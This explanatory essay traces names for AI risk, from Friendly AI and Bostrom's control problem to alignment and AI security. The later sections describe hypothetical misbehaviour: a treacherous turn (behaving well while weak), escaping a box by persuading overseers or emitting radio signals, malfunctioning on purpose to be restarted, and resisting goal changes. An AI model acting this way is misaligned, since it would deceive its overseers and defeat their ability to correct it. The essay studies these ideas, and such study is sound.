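# Names for the AI Risk Problem, from Friendly AI to Alignment and AI Security

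## The problem behind the names

Since 2001, researchers have used a series of names for the danger that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might act against human interests, and for the work of preventing it: Friendly AI, the control problem, value alignment, AI alignment, AI safety and, lately, AI security. Governments and companies have mostly preferred other terms, such as trustworthy, responsible or frontier AI. The names overlap but are not interchangeable. Some people use them only for superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than humans in almost every field, while others apply them to a credit-scoring program that a bank runs today. Two people can agree that AI safety deserves more money and still want to spend it on unrelated things, so it helps to distinguish the dangers before discussing the names.

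### Four dangers

Most of the older names referred to the problem of a capable system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, calls this misalignment and defines it as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people across most mental work.) The paper's example is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, but which hold up under the scrutiny of its human overseers. "Knows" has a very broad meaning here. It includes cases where training has instilled a bias, like an instinct, or has led the model to believe that some harmful action is good.

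Misuse can occur without misalignment, because a person deliberately directs the system towards harm, as when a hacker has a model help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In an accident, neither the person nor the system intends harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid may lack the information that a transmission line is due for maintenance, overload it, burn it out and cause a power cut. Shah and colleagues call such cases "mistakes", but Google DeepMind (2025) called them "accidents" when announcing the same paper, so usage varied even within one laboratory. The examples of misalignment, misuse and accident are all hypothetical.

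Present social harms, such as discrimination, are a different kind of category, defined by who suffers and when. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) mentions biased automated decisions that affect a person's hiring prospects, credit score or criminal record. The mechanism can vary, since a hiring program may rank equally qualified women below men because nobody tested it properly or because an employer wanted that result. Shah and colleagues sort dangers by mechanism and consider only harms severe enough to hurt humanity as a whole, so their scheme has no separate heading for discrimination. Their remaining heading, "structural risks", covers harms that arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

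Shah and colleagues admit that the boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The power cut is also hard to classify. Under their definitions, it is a mistake if the agent did not foresee the damage and misalignment if it did, and an investigator could not tell which from the burnt-out line.

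The dangers are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Against misuse, a developer can restrict access, guard the weights against theft and train the model to refuse harmful requests. These measures help little if the model itself is the adversary. For that case, Shah and colleagues propose better oversight during training and, if training fails, monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. For accidents, they think ordinary safety engineering helps a great deal, including testing, staged deployment and keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings.

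The remedies for misalignment and misuse sometimes conflict. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI carries catastrophic risk, and that aligned AGI carries a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably serves human goals can also serve those of a murderous human. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this tradeoff, but judge that many current techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. If they are even partly right, someone who uses "safety" to mean protection from both dangers is asking for two things that may conflict.

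### Wiener and Good

Two mathematicians described the problem of misaligned machines decades before it had a settled name. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. He thought machines that learn had already disproved this. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics their makers had not foreseen.

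Wiener worried about machines that act quickly on incomplete instructions. A machine may act faster than its operators can understand what it is doing, so they learn too late that they had a reason to switch it off. It also does what they told it to do, which may differ from what they wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If a machine is trained on war games whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, it may win on points even if the country does not survive. Wiener wrote that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

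In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, I. J. Good expected that a good enough machine would design better ones in an "explosion", and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) repeats the argument and defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (the passage is reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*).

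Five years earlier, Wiener had given a reason to doubt that condition. He compared the intelligent machine to a slave whose owner wants him both clever and obedient, and he held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Good was hopeful enough to open his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Both men saw the same danger but disagreed about how far anyone could control it. Good named the machine, but neither man named the danger, which Wiener placed among the consequences of automation.

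### What a name adds

Communication scholars use the term "framing" for the way a choice of words can steer an argument. Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Journalists using it identified a foreign civil war as the problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. Not every frame does all four things, and a single sentence may do several.

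A sentence near the start of the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is similarly compressed. It says that advanced AI capabilities strengthen the nation but also bring "new national security considerations that require coordinated action" by federal agencies. The problem is national security, the cause is advanced capability and the remedy is coordination within the government. It also includes a favourable judgment of the technology.

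A biased hiring program shows how the name given to a problem affects the way people understand it. Suppose the program rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group. If a critic calls this discrimination, the problem is that people have lost jobs they should have had. The cause lies with the employer and the vendor, and perhaps with past prejudice recorded in the data. People judge that someone has wronged the applicants, and the remedies that come to mind are compensation, an audit, a ban or a lawsuit. If an engineer calls the same thing misalignment, the problem is that the program doesn't do what its designers wanted. The cause is then a badly specified objective or poor training data, people judge the program more as they would a faulty part, and the obvious remedy is more technical work. Bristow and colleagues object to "misalignment" in such cases because they consider it a euphemism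 for harms that people would otherwise describe in more confronting terms.

Their second complaint about the word "alignment" applies to both the hypothetical machine and the hiring program. The word suggests two well-defined things that only need to be lined up. But people disagree over whether an AI system should follow their expressed preferences, revealed preferences, interests or values, and over whose should count when they conflict. An engineer who talks about aligning the hiring program has not said whether it should satisfy the employer or the applicants.

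Entman's best evidence that such wording influences people is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 percent took the certain option. They described the same programmes to other subjects in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, and only 22 percent took it. The difference is large, but it comes from a single choice on a questionnaire, made by people who had no earlier view of the imaginary disease. Researchers and officials who argue about AI for a living may be harder to sway. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience.

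Two of Entman's other points matter more for names than for news stories. The first is that frames work by omission as well as by emphasis, since an audience seldom thinks of a cause or a cure that nobody has mentioned. The second is that an accepted term is hard to abandon. Using an example from the sociologist William Gamson, Entman notes that once a term like "affirmative action" is established, a speaker who uses another one may lose credibility or not be understood. Someone who dislikes "AI safety" may likewise have to keep using it to reach the people who fund the work.

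### The people and bodies who used them

A fairly small number of organisations coined or spread the names; their founding dates below follow Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI; it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
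- The Future of Humanity Institute, which dates from 2005, was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford.
- The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation dating from 2014, is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
- The computer scientist Stuart Russell leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which opened in 2016.
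- The AI laboratories, chiefly OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021, started by people who had left OpenAI) and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems and also publish much of the research on their dangers.
- The British and American governments each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study and test advanced models.

These bodies spoke to different audiences: philosophers, programmers, donors, ministers and customers. A name that suited one audience could fail with another, which is one reason there are so many names. The useful questions about each name are who proposed it, for which audience, what it includes, what it leaves out and what became of it.

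Good proposed the term "ultraintelligent machine" and presented the ideas behind it in 1962 and 1963, at a conference on biocommunications and a meeting of electrical engineers. The term covers only machines that outdo every human at every intellectual activity, so it excludes criminals using ordinary software, failing power grids and unfair lenders. Later writers mostly used "superintelligence" instead, but they kept Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for the runaway improvement he had described.

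The table gives one dated use of each main name, though several of the names are older than the year beside them. Some documents use more than one name, such as the White House's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Date | Name | Dated use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | Friendly AI | Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, version 1.0 |
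| 2014 | Control problem | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* |
| 2016 | AI safety | The research paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| 2017–2018 | AI alignment, alongside the older "value alignment" | The AI Alignment Prize, the AI Alignment Newsletter and the Alignment Forum |
| 2023 | Trustworthy AI | Executive Order 14110, in its title |
| 2024 | Responsible AI | Bristow and colleagues, as a name for the whole field |
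| February 2025 | AI security | The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| April 2025 | Frontier AI | Shah and colleagues, on the misuse of "frontier AI systems" |
| September 2026 | Super Intelligence (SI) | Executive Order 14434, for all AI |

Unlike the others, the term in the last row names the technology and not a danger. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. An American official can therefore use the term for software already in daily use, while an AI researcher uses it for a machine that may never exist.

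## Friendly AI at the Singularity Institute, 2001 to 2014

"Friendly AI" was originally the name of the machine that the Singularity Institute intended to build. Yudkowsky planned a short paper on how such a machine could stay Friendly, but it took him eight months. He told a mailing list that a draft was ready in *“Friendly AI” appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The draft was more than twice as long as the AI design paper he had interrupted to write it.

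### The capital F

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined "Friendly AI" as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He capitalized the F to mark it as a technical term. It covered any outward behaviour that people would roughly call friendly, whatever process inside the machine produced it. He was not proposing that the machine have a pleasant manner, or that programmers copy the human instincts for friendship into it. An AI that ran a city's traffic and never spoke to anyone could be Friendly if it kept accidents to a minimum.

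Yudkowsky also expected the machine to work out much for itself. In his example, politicians on an imaginary planet fight over whether cars should drive on the left or the right. Both parties ultimately want fewer accidents, so the Friendly choice is whichever side turns out to be safer, and the programmers don't need to settle it in advance. He invented the example because he could not think of an interesting real dispute that reduces so neatly to a question of fact.

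"Friendly" did not mean obedient either. The institute's short introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), describes the task as building an AI whose nature people would have no trouble living with. In films and novels, people usually force orders on a machine against its innate nature, and the trouble starts when the restraint breaks. The article rejects this picture because an AI has no innate nature until somebody gives it one. It also argues that safeguards against a hostile machine come too late: "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

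Yudkowsky ruled out restraint partly because of the kind of machine he had in mind. He asked designers to assume that an AI might go from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours, rewrite its own goals and control advanced nanotechnology, so that nobody could shut it down. He defended this assumption as ordinary engineering caution, since a bridge built for tanks will also carry a minivan. But he also thought a very rapid rise was the most likely outcome, and readers who disagreed had less reason to accept the rest of his programme.

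### Goals that programmers can correct

Yudkowsky separated the question of what a Friendly AI should do from how to build one that would keep trying to do it. He called the first Friendship content, meaning whatever lets the AI make particular decisions correctly. He thought content was a small part of the work, though people enjoy arguing about it. The AI must also be able to learn what is Friendly (acquisition) and want to learn it (structure). He regarded structure as the part specific to Friendly AI, because learning is a problem for every branch of AI.

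*What is Friendly AI?* uses the example of a car factory to explain the structural problem. An AI's ultimate goal is to paint cars green, but the managers decide they want red ones. The AI predicts that if they change its goal, it will paint cars red. That outcome is worse by its present goal, so it resists the change, even without malice or fear of death.

The proposed remedy was to make the AI treat its goals as uncertain. If a programmer tells it that the sky is blue and later says that this was a mistake, a sensible AI drops the belief, because the programmer's word was its only reason for holding it. An AI could likewise treat its goals as estimates of something the programmers know more about. An instruction to use red paint would then be evidence about what it had been trying to do all along. This would let the programmers later correct their own mistakes about right and wrong. They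 would have to build in this uncertainty early, however, because an AI with fixed goals would also resist attempts to make them uncertain.

The article estimates that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with creating the AI. Nobody had an AI to test this on. Three years later, Yudkowsky described wiping out humanity as the easier problem, because people with enough computing power could do it by trial and error, while that power would not help them at all to make the AI Friendly. He warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

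### Coherent extrapolated volition

The 2001 book provisionally proposed that a Friendly AI should avoid causing involuntary pain or death and try to grant people's requests. But a request can be a poor guide to what a person wants. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives him box A respects his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was, and proposed that a Friendly AI should start from the volition of humankind as a whole.

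He put the proposal in a single long sentence, which he called poetic, and then explained it clause by clause. The AI would estimate what people would want if they:

- knew more, as Fred would if he had seen inside the boxes;
- thought faster, so that someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would find the simple method that another week's thought would have shown them;
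- were more the people they wished they were, so that if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the killing is no part of his volition;
- had grown up farther together, which means that the AI should model people arguing with and influencing one another, and not each person alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then act only where the results agreed. If it could not predict what humanity would decide, it should leave the options open. Agreement depended on how strong and settled preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a strong and settled preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. Under the closing clauses, people's volition would also determine which of their desires the AI should count and whether to rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

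Yudkowsky thought the AI should do less the further it had to extrapolate. It should allow for predictions that were too uncertain ("spread"), contradictory wishes ("muddle") and conclusions that the present person would find hard to understand ("distance"). It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, people's distant future selves might probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. The AI should not then fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions became too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down.

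Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky decided he had confused a procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a description of a nice place to live. Some of the rules about agreement belonged in the description. Extrapolated volition was only supposed to be an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure meant mainly to determine what should replace it. The replacement might be a constitution, or no AI at all. He wanted the procedure to be replaceable because he did not think programmers deserved a bigger say than anyone else, and because the rival schemes he knew of all depended on somebody getting a list of moral principles right at the first attempt.

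LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists three main problems: the procedure would be extremely hard to implement, human values may not converge, and Yudkowsky soon considered it obsolete. The second is the most serious. If people's values still differ however much they learn, the AI has little to act on, and a safe shutdown is the best result the proposal can offer. The wiki supports the first with Yudkowsky's remark that the task was "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", but he said this of ordinary programming, not of teaching an AI that was already generally intelligent. As for the third, he called only the essay obsolete, because of the confusion he had found in it. He kept the idea, though he allowed that he might scrap it in 2005.

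Bill Hibbard, another participant in the institute's mailing-list debates, raised a more practical objection in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He thought the proposal improved on the institute's earlier guidelines, which had relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but objected that it discounted politics in the years before superintelligence arrived. The objection has some merit. Yudkowsky had argued against regulating AI in 2001 because he thought no court could verify whether a project was making its machine Friendly, and Congress would probably settle for crude, unworkable prohibitions. He preferred informal pressure among researchers. He had therefore not chosen his vocabulary with officials in mind, which later became a problem.

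### How far the name travelled

Philosophers picked up the idea early. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) says it is crucial to give a superintelligence "human-friendly motivations", since it may become unstoppable. The term also appeared in the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its third edition (2010) reports Yudkowsky's view that designers should build friendliness in from the start while allowing for flaws in their own designs. Russell and Norvig explain friendliness as a desire not to harm humans, which leaves out the half of his definition about benefiting them. By April 2014 the term was in the title of a philosophy journal article, Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), which argued that control of the future might pass to machines quite suddenly, and that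 the machines might not share human values.

Most people who came across the phrase had read none of this and took it in its everyday sense. In a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, the blog Yudkowsky had founded, one commenter said the term made people think of an AI that is your friend or one that obeys orders. Another thought it had come to sound like a companion robot, a product that hardly existed when Yudkowsky chose the words. Capitalizing "Friendly" could not prevent such misunderstandings, particularly in conversation.

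The institute changed its name for reasons that had little to do with Friendliness. MIRI (2013) announced that Singularity University had bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the previous December, and that the institute had agreed as part of the deal to rename itself to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after market research. In *Greetings From The Executive Director*, in its March 2013 newsletter, the institute conceded that the new name hardly described its work, but called this "a feature, not a bug", because researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". At least one supporter, in the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, was glad to be rid of "Singularity", saying that the word had almost lost its meaning and gave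 newcomers strange first impressions.

The sale forced the institute to change its name, and its wish to recruit academics influenced which name it chose. The institute was also turning from publicity to mathematical research at the time, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. But it still called the subject of that research Friendly AI, even though the reasons it had given for choosing a plainer name for itself applied to that term too.

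### The 2014 debate on alternatives

On 15 June 2014, thirteen years after *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser (2014), asked LessWrong readers what else to call the work. In *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”*, he granted that the old term was the most established, but he found it too whimsical for a serious research programme and feared it might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot butler from *Star Wars*. He then considered the alternatives, mostly by imagining how a listener might object to each.

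"Safe AGI" and "AGI safety" were easy to understand, and governments like to say that they are paying to keep the public safe. A friend worried that other AI researchers would hear an accusation that their own work was unsafe. Muehlhauser had never met that reaction, and noted that researchers already used phrases such as "safe reinforcement learning" without offense. He was more concerned that "safe AGI" would sound impossible, because people would doubt that anyone could guarantee the safety of a system that was smarter than they were, acted freely in the world and invented new technologies. "High-assurance AGI" had the same problem, but worse. Engineers use "high assurance" for systems, such as autopilots, that they design from the ground up to meet very strong guarantees, which was close to what MIRI hoped to do for AGI. But he expected nobody to believe that an AGI could ever be as dependable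 as the software that controls European trains.

Muehlhauser took the term "AGI control" from Bostrom. It seemed more believable because it suggests containment, and most people find it easier to imagine locking up a dangerous machine than designing one that is safe without confinement. He did not think containment would work in the end, but he was content for listeners to find that out later. The drawback was that the term might make some of them think of slavery and ask about the rights of sentient machines.

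He liked the moral terms least. "Ethical AGI" sounded like philosophy, which many people consider confused and unproductive, and it seemed to imply that there are objective moral facts. It also suggested, wrongly in his view, that most of the work was in choosing the machine's goals. "Beneficial AGI" was somewhat better, but like "Friendly AI" it brought to mind cranks writing long, math-free pieces about how nice an AGI ought to be. He concluded that he disliked "AGI safety" least.

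Nearly all of this was guesswork about how imagined listeners would react. The most useful reply came from a commenter, addressed by Muehlhauser as Toby, who talked to parts of the British government about the risks of AGI. He called "Friendly AI" an "albatross around our necks" and said he could never use it in those meetings without seriously undermining his case. He does not seem to have tried, so this was also a prediction, but he knew the officials. He added that nobody had chosen the term with policy makers or academics in mind.

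Yudkowsky disliked "safe AI" for two reasons. First, it suggested that AI systems are basically fine apart from a few dangers, which somebody can patch or keep in check by installing a conscience. He believed that the vast majority of possible self-improving systems would be indifferent to human survival, so engineers had to design a good one from scratch. Second, he considered "safe" a "technophobic codeword". Most of MIRI's supporters loved technology and had watched campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified food use the word to demand endless precautions against tiny risks, so they would expect the same from MIRI. He thought no serious cryptographer would put his name to something called "safe computing". He liked that "Friendly AI" did not sound like anything much, and suggested Greek or Latin roots for a replacement, which should perhaps not sound like anything either.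 One reader proposed "Certus-AI", from the Latin for dependable, and another pointed out that it recalls "certifiable". Failing that, Yudkowsky preferred "high-assurance AI".

Muehlhauser answered that the order of the words mattered. Bruce Schneier, the security expert whom Yudkowsky had mentioned, might refuse to endorse "safe computing", but he happily worked in a field called "computer security". Researchers in such a field promise only to pursue a reasonable degree of security, whereas calling a product "safe" means claiming that somebody has achieved it. Muehlhauser also thought that Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong people. MIRI had enough technophiles but needed brilliant researchers, and a home-made term put them off, as did an arrogant tone and an apparent ignorance of related work. He admitted that "safety" might suggest a short list of faults to patch, but he regarded the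 term as a first step. Once listeners accepted AGI safety as a reasonable subject, someone could explain why it required a new design from the ground up.

### Which predictions came true

For about a decade Muehlhauser seemed to have judged the audience better than Yudkowsky. AI researchers put "AI safety" in the titles of their papers without feeling accused, and in 2023 two governments put it in the names of their new institutes, much as he had expected. In 2025 the British government changed "Safety" in its institute's name to "Security", the word Muehlhauser had used to defend "safety". The change supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of "safety" only loosely, since he had expected trouble from MIRI's technophile supporters, not from a ministry.

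Yudkowsky's other objection has held up better. Many people stayed on the first rung of the ladder and now use "AI safety" for any harmful failure, including many that ordinary testing can fix, so anyone who means the danger of extinction has to say so. Two of the commenters anticipated this. One complained that "safe AGI" would include machines that are unFriendly but too stupid to be dangerous, and another that the proposed names combined several different goals.

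Neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky foresaw the term "alignment", which MIRI adopted in late 2014. It was not on Muehlhauser's list, though it is quite close to the colourless technical term that Yudkowsky had asked for. In its history page, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki, MIRI describes its early work as "ASI alignment" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) and notes in brackets that the term "alignment" came more than a decade later.

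### What the old name had covered

A machine that does nothing is safe, but by the 2001 definition it is not Friendly, because it benefits nobody. This difference mattered to one of the 2014 commenters, who expected governments and the rich to want the safest and most controlled AGI they could get, and to use it to automate work that people already do. The commenter thought a Friendly AGI could go much further in achieving human goals. The word "Friendly" also raised the question of who was supposed to benefit, which "safe" and "aligned" leave open. Under extrapolated volition, the answer was everyone alive, however impractical that was.

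Some writers still defend the word "friendly". One argued in 2026 that an ant has no reason to care how well a human's goals match its own as long as the human is friendly to ants, and that no human can be safe for an ant because the difference in power is too great. The same writer liked "friendliness" because it describes an active choice to be benevolent, while "safe" and "aligned" describe a passive state.

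This is a good argument against relying on restraint, and close to the one the institute made in 2001 for shaping an AI's nature instead of imposing orders on it. It works less well against "alignment", because a human who is reliably good to ants must already share some of their goals, such as keeping the nest dry. It also treats friendliness as a disposition, whereas Yudkowsky had defined it by what the machine does, and a gardener who is fond of ants can still drown a colony by watering the lawn.

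## The control problem in Bostrom and Russell

Muehlhauser had borrowed "AGI control" from Bostrom, who named the problem after the builders' task. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) introduced the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". He thought the problem looked difficult and that people would probably get only one chance to solve it, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences.

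Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build nests and watch for the cat. One sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame owls before bringing one home. The others reply that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind find it very difficult to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on, and they worry that the flock will return before they have solved "the control problem". The fable contains most of what the term later suggested to readers. There is one owl, it is far stronger than the sparrows, and they have to be ready before it arrives.

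### Two agency problems

Bostrom took the structure of the control problem from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act in its interest, but the agent may have interests of its own. An AI project has an ordinary problem of this kind if the people who pay for the machine don't build it themselves. The sponsor, who could be anyone from a single person to humanity as a whole, may worry that a disloyal programmer will sabotage the work. Bostrom thought familiar methods could deal with this, such as background checks, careful records of every change to the software, and several independent auditors. But these methods cost money and slow the work, so a project in a close race may skimp on them.

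A different problem arises between the project and the machine, because a superintelligence may harm the project's interests once it is running, even if every programmer is loyal. Employers usually judge people by their record, and engineers test new technology in the laboratory or in small trials before they release it. Bostrom argued that neither method works here, because a machine that can plan may behave well while it is weak in order to gain its freedom, then turn on its makers. He called this a "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how a machine will behave afterwards, since a dangerous machine would also pass.

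Bostrom is not quite consistent about what "the control problem" covers. In the text, he divides "this control problem" into the two parts, but in his summary box he uses the name only for the part between the project and the machine. Later writers mostly used the narrower sense, which leaves out the relations among the humans.

### What the machine can do and what it wants

Since observation would not be enough, Bostrom considered two other classes of remedy. Capability control limits what the system can do. Its aim, John Danaher explained in his summary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), is to make the machine harmless whatever its motivations are. Motivation selection tries to give the system motivations that would not lead it to do harm.

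The simplest example of capability control is keeping the machine in a box. The builders remove any robotic arms, cut the connection to the internet and let the machine communicate only through a channel they watch. Bostrom pointed out that this might not be enough, because a computer could generate radio signals just by shuffling the electrons in its circuits. A metal cage would block the signals, but he wondered how many similar gaps people had overlooked.

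People are another weak point, because somebody has to read what the machine writes, and it may persuade or trick that person into letting it out. The builders could restrict it to plain text, or even to yes-or-no answers, but each restriction makes it less useful. A completely isolated machine would be useless, and nobody could safely study it either. If it expected engineers to examine it after a failure, it could deliberately malfunction in the way most likely to make them switch it on again.

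Motivation selection could be applied to an oracle, Bostrom's term for a machine that only answers questions. Giving it the goal of answering every question as accurately as possible would be unsafe, because it might seize the world's computers to work on a hard question or manipulate people into asking easy ones. Bostrom suggested the more modest goal of answering one question, already loaded into its memory, using only the resources set aside for it, and then stopping. The operators would reset the machine before asking another question.

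This is an example of what Bostrom called domesticity, a motivation to act only on a small scale. It would be easier to define than a complete set of human values, but the definition still depends on words like "resources" and "impact". A superintelligence might discover that human ideas about the physical world were badly mistaken, as chemists' belief in phlogiston was, and the goal would then have to make sense in terms its programmers had never heard of. Bostrom recommended combining domesticity with a box, so that the machine could not leave and would not want to even if it found a way.

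Bostrom also included far more ambitious goals under motivation selection, such as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Much of the Friendly AI programme therefore became part of the control problem, though few people would guess this from the word "control".

### Why containment was only a stopgap

Bostrom called capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". He doubted that people could design a barrier that would hold against something much cleverer than themselves. If a machine's makers limit its intelligence too little, it may find a way to make itself smarter, but if they limit it too much, it is only another piece of dumb software. Some other project can also still build a machine without the limits.

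Even a safeguard that works as designed may fail because of the people who operate it. One of Bostrom's safeguards is the tripwire, which shuts the system down when it detects something suspicious. For example, the designers could install a fake internet connection in a machine that is not supposed to seek one, and see whether it tries to use it. But the tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers turn the machine back on, or make a token change so that the alarm doesn't sound next time.

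*Superintelligence 13*, a December 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, since both give people time to find a better solution but are not solutions themselves. It then suggests that this view may be too pessimistic, because a restrained machine might be almost as useful as one that shared its makers' goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable position.

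Bostrom thought the lasting solution had to come from motivation selection, but that builders would have limited time to do it. A simple machine may be unable to represent a human value at all. Once it can understand the value, it may also be clever enough to resist having its goals changed, for the same reason as the car-painting AI in the institute's 2001 article. The builders would have to install the right goals before the machine could resist, and get them right in the first system to become superintelligent.

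### One opponent and one chance

The word "control" made the machine sound like an opponent to be restrained. Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes the control problem as one of "containing existential risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This reading emphasizes restraints such as boxes and tripwires, which Bostrom trusted less than shaping the machine's motives. It is still a natural reading of the word, and his chapter encourages it by discussing restraints first.

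*Superintelligence 13* reports that the science writer Brian Clegg was not convinced that people would find it so hard to pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The writer Kevin Kelly thought that engineers would keep correcting AI systems as they always had, changing a machine's algorithms if society disliked its decisions. He could not see why anyone would build a machine that nobody could alter.

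Kelly's argument works for machines that can't resist correction or don't foresee it. Bostrom's concern was with a machine that does foresee it and has a reason to prevent it, whatever its goal. A machine could have such a reason even if nobody designed it to be unalterable, but it would also need the power to act on it. If AI systems improve slowly, people may see a clumsy attempt at resistance long before a successful one, and will have more than one chance to respond. If a system gains an overwhelming advantage quickly, cutting its power may not be possible. So the disagreement is largely about how fast the machines will improve, which the term "control problem" leaves open.

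### Who controls whom

The phrase also leaves out the aims of the person in control. Bostrom asks how a sponsor can get a superintelligence that would realise "the sponsor's goals", and a solution would work equally well for a sponsor who wanted to rule the world. His ordinary agency problem doesn't cover this case either, because it concerns staff who betray the sponsor.

A political scientist commenting on *Superintelligence 13* noticed how often the other readers wrote "we", "us" and "our", and objected that politics always includes "them" as well. Governments can hire talented engineers for hostile purposes. Even within one country, several security agencies compete for money and keep secrets from one another, and some will be less careful than others without meaning any harm. The commenter warned that people who ignored this were in danger of "spinning fairy tales", but did not think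 it invalidated the technical proposals.

The criticism applies more to the readers than to the book, which discusses races between projects and the benefits of collaboration at some length. But people who had not read the book had only the name to go by. "The control problem" sounds like something engineers could solve once for everyone, and it raises the question of power less plainly than "who should control AI?" does.

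### Many machines and slow failures

The economist Robin Hanson thought a population of AIs was a better picture than the fable's single owl, which arrives all at once. *Superintelligence 13* attributes to him the argument that people trust their neighbours because they live under the same institutions, not because they are confident of sharing the same values. By this argument, bringing AIs into those institutions would matter more than giving each of them the right goals.

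Bostrom had considered this possibility and thought it depended on a balance of power, since fines and lawsuits can't restrain an agent that is stronger than everyone else together. He also thought that keeping the peace was not enough. He imagined a billionaire who sets up a charitable foundation and lets a random word generator choose its mission. The foundation obeys the law and pays its staff properly, so it doesn't endanger the species, but it wastes the fortune. After a chapter on worlds with many powerful AIs, he concluded that having many might only add new coordination problems, and returned to the question of how to keep a single one safe.

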